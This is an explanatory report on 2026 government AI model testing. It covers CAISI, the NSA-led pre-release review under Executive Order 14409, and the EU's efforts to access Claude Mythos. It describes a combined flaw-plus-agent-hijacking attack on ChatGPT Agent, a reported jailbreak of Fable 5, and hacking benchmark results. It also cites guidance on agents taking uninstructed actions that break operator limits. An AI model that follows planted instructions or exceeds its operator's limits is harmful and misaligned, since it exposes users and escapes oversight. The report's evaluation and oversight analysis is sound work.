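The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where officials can ask questions whose correct answers are secret. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only the government can properly check whether a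 model contains classified information and might reveal it (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

The published terms set no minimum testing time, do not specify which models a company must submit, and attach no consequence to declining. Some of the work is shared research rather than inspection. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company contributing its expertise to improve test methods.

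### More than 40 evaluations

CAISI said in the May announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. AISI, which has several times CAISI's funding, had reported evaluating more than 30 models by the previous December.

Very little about these evaluations is public. CAISI and AISI published their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models. For most other evaluations, the public does not know which model CAISI tested, how long the testing lasted, which safeguards were off, or what CAISI found.

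It is unclear what counts as an evaluation. The announcement gives the figure of 40 right after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release "and other research", so the total could include any of these. Tests of three versions of one model could count as one evaluation or three. About 20 months had passed since the first agreements, an average of two evaluations a month. CAISI's staff of about 30 also write guidance and study foreign models. They could manage two evaluations a month like those in AISI's light tier, which take a few days each, but not two full expert studies, so many of the evaluations were presumably short and automated.

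Officials with access to CAISI's files can confirm the total number of tests and how many led a company to change something, but outsiders can't.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented result on an American product comes from July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which let its team learn how the system was built. The team then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session, then impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

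CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a document. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

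This is a good result for a voluntary arrangement. CAISI's staff needed their knowledge of both conventional computer security and the weaknesses of AI agents to see that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous. But the flaws were in a product that customers were already using, so early access did not prevent the exposure.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that both companies made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work, then refers readers to the companies' own posts. The public learned the details from OpenAI, and a company that writes the only detailed account of a test also chooses which flaws to describe.

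### Chinese models, tested without permission

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI tested the models on hacking, software engineering and general knowledge, and found significant security vulnerabilities in them. In November it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026.

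For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to the developer, Z.ai, so the company could not watch the tests. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

CAISI could then check Z.ai's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written. CAISI also tested hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, on which Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw for no obviously criminal purpose.

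CAISI still learned nothing about how Z.ai trained the model, and it warned that the version on the company's own servers might behave differently. Anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so the refusal rates matter less than they would for a closed model. But these results are easier to check than anything CAISI has published under its agreements, because an outside laboratory with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the tests that use public questions.

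Much more is public about CAISI's tests of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which gave it no special access, than about its tests for the American companies that cooperated.

### Why the system cards credit AISI and not CAISI

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared what CAISI and AISI had contributed to recent releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found but none that CAISI had found.

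Funding is the most obvious explanation. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of AISI's, but it appears to leave out the loan.

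Given this difference in funding, it is unsurprising that neither card credits CAISI with finding a flaw, even if its staff are as good as AISI's and have the same access. If the institutes find flaws in proportion to their funding, each credited flaw has a one-in-seven chance of being CAISI's. If the two cards together credit five flaws, and each find is independent, the chance that none is CAISI's is (6/7)⁵, or about 46%. For ten flaws, it is about 21%.

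CAISI and AISI may not have had the same access or done the same work. From May to August 2025, AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and met the company's engineers about once a week. OpenAI showed AISI its internal policy guidance and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This work produced the more than a dozen vulnerability reports described earlier. CAISI found its two flaws in a separate project on agent security, which OpenAI called "preliminary." Attacking a model's safeguards also produces more flaws for a company to credit than measuring the model's abilities does. If CAISI spends more of its time on national security measurements, a system card will understate its work.

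Secrecy could have the same effect. A company can't publish a finding from a classified test, and it chooses which other findings to mention. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly credited CAISI. Anthropic released Fable in the same week that newspapers reported the halt to CAISI's publications, and it may have become more careful about what it attributed to CAISI, though this is only a guess from the timing. According to the press, the halt applied to CAISI's own reports, not to what companies could write.

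The least likely explanation, at least for Fable, is that it was never tested. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government's order took it offline.

The comparison is decent evidence that AISI does more than CAISI to repair companies' safeguards. The 2025 figures, which predate the halt, also support this. The comparison is much weaker evidence of how well CAISI understands the models' abilities, since that knowledge could be in classified reports that no system card would mention.

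### How the White House restricted CAISI

In April, shortly before the May agreements, the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attribute his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

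The announcement of the May agreements disappeared from CAISI's website within days. Gold, citing unnamed sources, reports that the White House asked for the announcement to be deleted because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. NIST had already sent the news to subscribers in an email bulletin.

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a classified hacking benchmark. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Some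 people in the administration thought the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. According to Gizmodo, CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Gold's sources said it also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. Losing those meetings would be the more serious restriction, because test results are of little use to a government if the testers can't explain them to decision-makers. When the administration cut off access to Mythos and Fable in June, officials reportedly briefed Fall on the models' abilities, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's own evaluations had little influence on what happened.

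In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

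Critics fear officials could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. CAISI already belonged to a department whose secretary answers to the president, so it never had the protection of a separate regulator. But NIST has a long tradition of neutral measurement, and its staff have less reason than a president's advisers to care whether a result is embarrassing. Still, accurate measurements don't protect anyone if nobody in power reads them, and CAISI had that problem in June.

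A developer might hesitate to show weaknesses to testers who report to the people who decide whether its product stays on the market. No company is known to have withdrawn from its agreement for this reason, and OpenAI has publicly called for more support and funding for CAISI.

Congress has considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Writing CAISI's role into law would make it harder for an administration to sideline it, but Transformer notes that more money alone would not give it authority over companies or other agencies.

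### What CAISI has published since June

NIST's list of CAISI's output includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, dated July 8, a joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a later assessment of GLM-5.3. All three models are Chinese, and the list includes no separate report on an American model since the halt. The Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research".

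Even so, results on American models have come out as points of comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that most people could not use at the time:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by more than ten times the standard error of the difference. GPT-5.5 leads on CTF-Archive by about five points, with a standard error of about four, so its lead could easily be due to chance. The table shows that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building attacks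 but not clearly better at hacking puzzles.

CAISI tested the American models with the surrounding filters switched off but their refusal training still in place. Its scores may therefore understate the capabilities of "helpful-only" versions, the kind AISI requests.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model. Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27, so the assessment gave defenders an early idea of what anyone would soon be able to download. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of success, whereas the best models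 did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

CAISI's other publications in late 2026 are guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The advice includes restricting an agent's internet access to an approved list, stating the task's limits in its instructions, and monitoring for unexpected activity. AISI had done none of these adequately in its July tests.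 The ninth practice is to notify the government, so the guidance is also a request for information, though companies can ignore it.

On November 24, CAISI published a draft on how to measure uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

### The case for secrecy

The administration had a serious reason for the June halt. Gizmodo reports that it came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A criminal can use a public ranking of models' ability to build attacks to choose which one to try to steal or jailbreak. Details of a failed safeguard help attackers until the company fixes it. Publishing the test questions lets developers train their models on them, which invalidates the test, and shows foreign governments what American officials worry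 about.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He acknowledged the risk that adversaries will steal AI technology or tamper with American systems, and praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help researchers and companies improve their own tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

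The events of 2026 support Budd's position on overall scores. AISI published detailed hacking results for Mythos Preview in April, and later said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. CAISI's own July assessment gave scores for both models, so keeping similar scores out of a separate CAISI report protects very little. The case for secrecy is much stronger for attack methods, unrepaired flaws and biology results, and AISI also withholds some of these.

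CAISI could publish less sensitive facts without giving attackers much help. For each model, it could state when it ran the tests, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the company had fixed the flaws CAISI found. Outsiders could then notice when a major model was missing, as they could with a list of AISI's tests.

### The five tests

The published examples suggest that CAISI gets specific information. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were specific problems that OpenAI's engineers could repair, and the assessments of Chinese models give scores for particular tasks. The figure of "more than 40 evaluations" lacks this detail.

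CAISI can check the information because its staff run the models. Outsiders can repeat parts of its work on Chinese models, but they have to rely on CAISI and the developers for information about American ones.

The agreements let CAISI test models before release, which makes timely information possible, but the public can't tell how often CAISI gets enough time. It found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after launch. The Kimi K3 results arrived before the planned release of the weights, but CAISI had no power to delay that release.

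Tests in classified settings and with safeguards off almost certainly give the government information it could not read elsewhere. These tests are probably CAISI's greatest advantage over a purely civilian tester, but they are also the part of its work the public is least able to judge.

Companies have acted on CAISI's findings, most clearly when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day. There is weaker evidence that the US government acts on them. CAISI appears to have had little say in June 2026, when the government made its most drastic decision yet about a frontier model.

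## The 2026 US framework for reviewing models before release

CAISI negotiated its testing agreements with each company separately. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary process for reviewing models before release and gave the central role to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Over the next two months, the administration forced one leading developer to withdraw its best models and asked another to hold back a launch. It then finished the detailed rules, which it has kept secret.

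### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to build the scheme. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The scheme has four steps:

1. The departments write a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means skill at hacking, and set a threshold on it.
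2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a covered frontier model. Developers can ask about a model that is still in development. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see its own score.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
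4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The government's access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk (somebody with legitimate access leaking or stealing the model). The order left the wording of these terms to the later framework. It also bars the use of section 3 to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Trump could not have created such a requirement by himself. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a permit system needs a basis in statute, and that the order cites none.

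### Where the 30 days end

The order counts its 30-day review period back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before public release. Press accounts commonly count it from public release instead, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) does. If a developer gives the government a model on September 1 and plans to let selected banks and power companies use it from October 1, the 30 days will be over by then, but the public release will still have no date. As Just Security notes, the order sets no limit on the trusted-partner stage, so a developer and the government could keep a model there indefinitely. The order also sets no minimum length for the review, so a developer could offer the government two days and still comply.

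Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes an earlier draft, from May, with a longer window of up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI czar in March, helped persuade him to wait and dropped his opposition once the window was 30 days. Sacks said the shorter period let American laboratories take part without delaying releases.

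That is only true if a developer can move quickly from trusted partners to the public. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available only to a restricted group of customers for about two weeks that summer, at the government's request. Gizmodo also describes the draft's 90 days as the period before wider release. If the draft defined the period that way, the final order shortened the government's own review of a model but no longer tied it to the date of public release.

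### Two interventions in June

The government intervened twice after Trump signed the order and before the framework existed. First, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic, officials offered only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which this technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

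This account comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. Anthropic also says that testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The Brennan Center reports that Commerce apparently acted on a tip from another company. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

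Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access on July 1, 19 days after the letter. Parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 in the meantime, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, without a legal order. After the company showed officials its launch plans and what the model could do, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked it to release the model only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began on June 26 with about 20 partners, and its chief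 executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).

OpenAI complied, but argued in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. On July 8, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

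### Whether companies can really refuse

The scheme is arguably voluntary, since a developer that declines breaks no rule in the order. Just Security expects courts to quickly stop any attempt to run a permit system without legislation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed a draft of the rules in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. Large developers may gain from the scheme, since it gives them a say in who gets early access to the most advanced models and lets them draw on the government's authority when competing with smaller rivals.

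Critics with different politics reply that companies have no real choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the order of events. Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, and two weeks later OpenAI dropped its planned open launch and waited for permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary licensing system, and says nobody knows the requirements for a licence, including the officials who would grant it. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute as saying that companies can decline the program but "can't decline the label," meaning the designation.

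Koopman's point is weaker for unreleased models, because the NSA needs the developer's help to benchmark a model that isn't yet on sale. The order itself attaches no penalty to the label, though an official looking for a reason to use export controls might well find it useful.

The Fable case is also poor evidence for the Center for American Progress's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests, because Anthropic had cooperated with the testing of Fable, though it had refused the Pentagon's contract terms in a separate dispute. This makes it harder for other developers to tell whether cooperating would protect them. Suppose that joining the scheme delays a release by three days, and that a developer fears a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's. Counting only lost days, joining is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 3/19, or about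 16 percentage points. A developer that has seen a cooperative rival's models shut down has little reason to expect so large a reduction.

The GPT-5.6 request is better evidence for the critics' view. OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked, and officials did not need to cite a law. The scheme is legally voluntary, but a developer that declines relies on the restraint of officials who showed in June that they could take a product off the market in an evening.

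### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. Officials went through the document with invited companies the next day. They did not plan to publish it, and companies outside the meetings learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

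People briefed on those meetings gave Axios the fullest account for its August 4 report, *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

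Officials encouraged companies to share model versions close to public release instead of early ones. This reduces the risk that the government tests a different model from the one the public gets, a concern the Ada Lovelace Institute raised about AISI.

Companies were still confused in September. Sources for another Axios report, *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), said they did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models, or which models counted. One paraphrased the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

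Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text on August 7 and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

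On October 30 the government withheld all the records it had found, 30 documents totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", as withheld under Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another statute protects) and Exemption 5 (privileged internal material).

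The claim that the framework is classified is odd, because *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. Either that report was wrong, the document was classified later, or only part of it is classified. The government maintains that it cannot separate out any part for release. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework, so those remain unknown too.

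### Who takes part, and Meta's position

The government has not published a list of participants. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. It doesn't name xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, but the list may be incomplete. Attending on August 4 is a much smaller commitment than handing over a model.

In June, Meta was not among the five companies that had agreements with CAISI. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported on June 24 that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. The framework came five weeks later, so the agreement in the headline was presumably a testing agreement of the kind CAISI uses. Meta was among the participants in August, which suggests that it had moved closer to the scheme, but there is no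 public confirmation that it signed anything. The framework excludes open models, which could matter more to Meta than to its rivals because Meta has long released model weights. It could keep any open model outside the review without refusing a request.

No completed review under the finished framework is publicly known. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" and described many conversations with frontier developers. He did not name the developers or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, and Defense One concluded that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating. In June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for the government and then released it to approved partners, a sequence similar to the order's. But this happened before the rules were finished, and OpenAI mentions previewing the model's capabilities without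 describing any government test.

### The request about Britain's AISI

In September, the administration asked developers to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AISI did. The request may have been broader. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes a request that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not share new models with AISI at all before release.

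If US agencies only get access to a model first, AISI can still test it while trusted partners have it, provided the developer doesn't rush that stage. A ban on sharing before release would end the access that makes AISI useful to the British government, without any decision by a British official or an AI company.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the Telegraph is the only source for the reported reversal. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework itself prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. AISI's access has always depended on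 the goodwill of companies, and since September it has also depended on the US government's.

### One agency's threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes federal research centres as independent assessors. The order is less clear about the director's role. It first gives three departments the job of determining the threshold, then says "such a determination" belongs to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, one official makes the final decision on designation, and the order provides no appeal.

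The NSA is also a customer. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA has used versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants the best hacking tools may judge a dangerous model differently from one that only defends hospitals. The order's terms on "use", which aren't public, could keep the review separate from this work.

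The best reply is that few other agencies understand hacking as well. CISA, which shares responsibility for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff, and the White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center. Gold reported for CNN that some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

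### Secret criteria

A developer planning a training run can't find out from any public document whether its model will be covered, how a review might end, or how to contest the result. Semafor reports that people in the industry fear companies left out of the briefings won't opt in, because they don't know enough about what they would be joining. This is unfair to those companies, and it is also a practical problem because the scheme is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted by Fortune, objected on behalf of the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

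The administration's defenders cite national security and say the document will keep changing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued more broadly at a security conference in August that, because AI moves so quickly, a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its own process (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). He wants a flexible structure that lets the government and companies exchange information.

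De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, concedes that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that export-control rules have for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. She proposes a maximum length for reviews, a short list of possible outcomes with written reasons, a way to appeal, and a rule that the developer may release the model when time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power.

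Cairncross's objection doesn't defeat her proposal. A numerical capability threshold might go out of date quickly, and publishing the benchmark's questions would ruin the benchmark, but a new model wouldn't make a deadline or a right of appeal out of date. The choice of trusted partners also needs public criteria, since early access is commercially valuable. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and found no published rules for choosing them.

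### Risks and models outside the review

The benchmark in the order covers only hacking, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a biological weapon and still fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are narrow, major developers decline to take part, or the review is too short. De Mooy adds that the scheme covers one model at a time, while some dangers come from many agents working together with tools and shared data.

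A defender of the order's focus on hacking could answer that models' most alarming advance in 2026 was in hacking, and that CAISI can test for other risks under its own agreements. The August framework may also cover more risks than the order, since its reported definition refers to national security risks in general. But a wider definition helps little without tests for the added risks.

Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. The government can download and test them without permission once they are released, as CAISI does with Chinese models, but by then nobody can recall the weights. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones, which a developer can still withdraw or repair. Cairncross wants American open models to become the world's first choice, which is a reason both to avoid burdening their developers and to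 find out what the models can do before the rest of the world adopts them. Officials told companies in August that they might include open models later, according to Mitchell.

### The five tests

A classified benchmark should produce specific information, namely a score and the tasks behind it. No score is public, so the public cannot tell whether the results identify particular abilities or flaws.

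Government staff would run the model themselves, so the government could check the information. Outsiders couldn't check it, and neither could a developer if officials decided not to share the assessment.

If a developer grants the full window of 30 calendar days, the review has at least 20 working days, barring public holidays, which meets the European code of practice's standard for timeliness. But a developer can offer less, and the preference for nearly finished models means the review comes late for risks from the developer's internal use.

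Results from a secret benchmark on an unreleased model would almost certainly be new to the NSA. Whether any exist is unknown.

In June, before the framework was complete, the government used information about frontier models to restrict GPT-5.6 after a preview and Fable 5 after an apparent tip. No review under the framework is publicly known to have led to a decision, but the results and even the rules are secret, so it is unknown whether any has.

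## The European Commission's attempt to learn about Claude Mythos

Until August 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, could not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos or order the company to explain it. British officials had tested the model by mid-April, while the Commission had only met with the company. On August 2, the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, gained the power to demand information and access. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a version of Mythos.

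### Five months of negotiation

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and supplied it through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* cites a news agency report that the first 40 major technology companies invited were all American. Commission officials met Anthropic on April 15. Their spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said afterwards, "We have received certain information." He noted that Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which in his view obliges a developer to assess a model's risks even if it does not offer the model in Europe.

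The European Parliament's internal market committee discussed Mythos with officials from the Commission and ENISA on May 6. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By May 11, the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times, but Anthropic had still not let the Commission use the model (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling for ENISA to get access (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

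Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that they were due there on May 28 to learn more about the model's abilities and ask for access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to May 29. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

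Anthropic had only offered access, and an ENISA official said in June that the agency had no active access. The two sides were still discussing how to keep the model secure in European hands, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On June 12 the US export-control order forced Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5, the version after Mythos Preview. On September 10, 148 days after the first meeting and just over 100 days after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

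The American order accounts for only 18 of those days, but US restrictions may have delayed ENISA for longer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 at first returned only for approved US organisations, and describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access.

### How a confidential briefing works

In a confidential briefing, a developer's staff describe a model to officials who cannot use it themselves. The company typically sends policy staff, and adds engineers or researchers if it expects technical questions. They may show slides, selected test results or a demonstration. The two sides usually agree beforehand whether officials can keep copies, take notes and tell colleagues in other agencies. The terms of the Commission's meetings with Anthropic are not public, nor is a list of participants. Companies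 have a reason to speak instead of sending files, because the EU's freedom-of-information rules cover documents the Commission holds.

Little of what Anthropic told the Commission is public. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the Parliament on May 6 that her office's analysis of Mythos had found "significant capabilities", especially in hacking. Her office had not used the model, so its analysis must have relied on Anthropic's statements and other people's tests. AISI had published its results for Mythos Preview two days before the Commission's first meeting with Anthropic. If Anthropic told the Commission only that Mythos was very good at hacking, officials learned less from the meeting than they could have learned from AISI's published results.

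Officials also struggle to check what companies tell them. A company could truthfully report that its model broke into eight out of ten systems, but if its staff picked those ten from 100 that the model attacked, the success rate could be as low as 8%. An official with access to the model can run a new test, while one with only notes must rely on having asked the right questions during the meeting, such as how many attempts the model made, what they cost, and which safeguards were on. Officials may not even know whether a company is overstating or understating its model's abilities, since it wants customers to find its security product powerful and regulators to find it safe.

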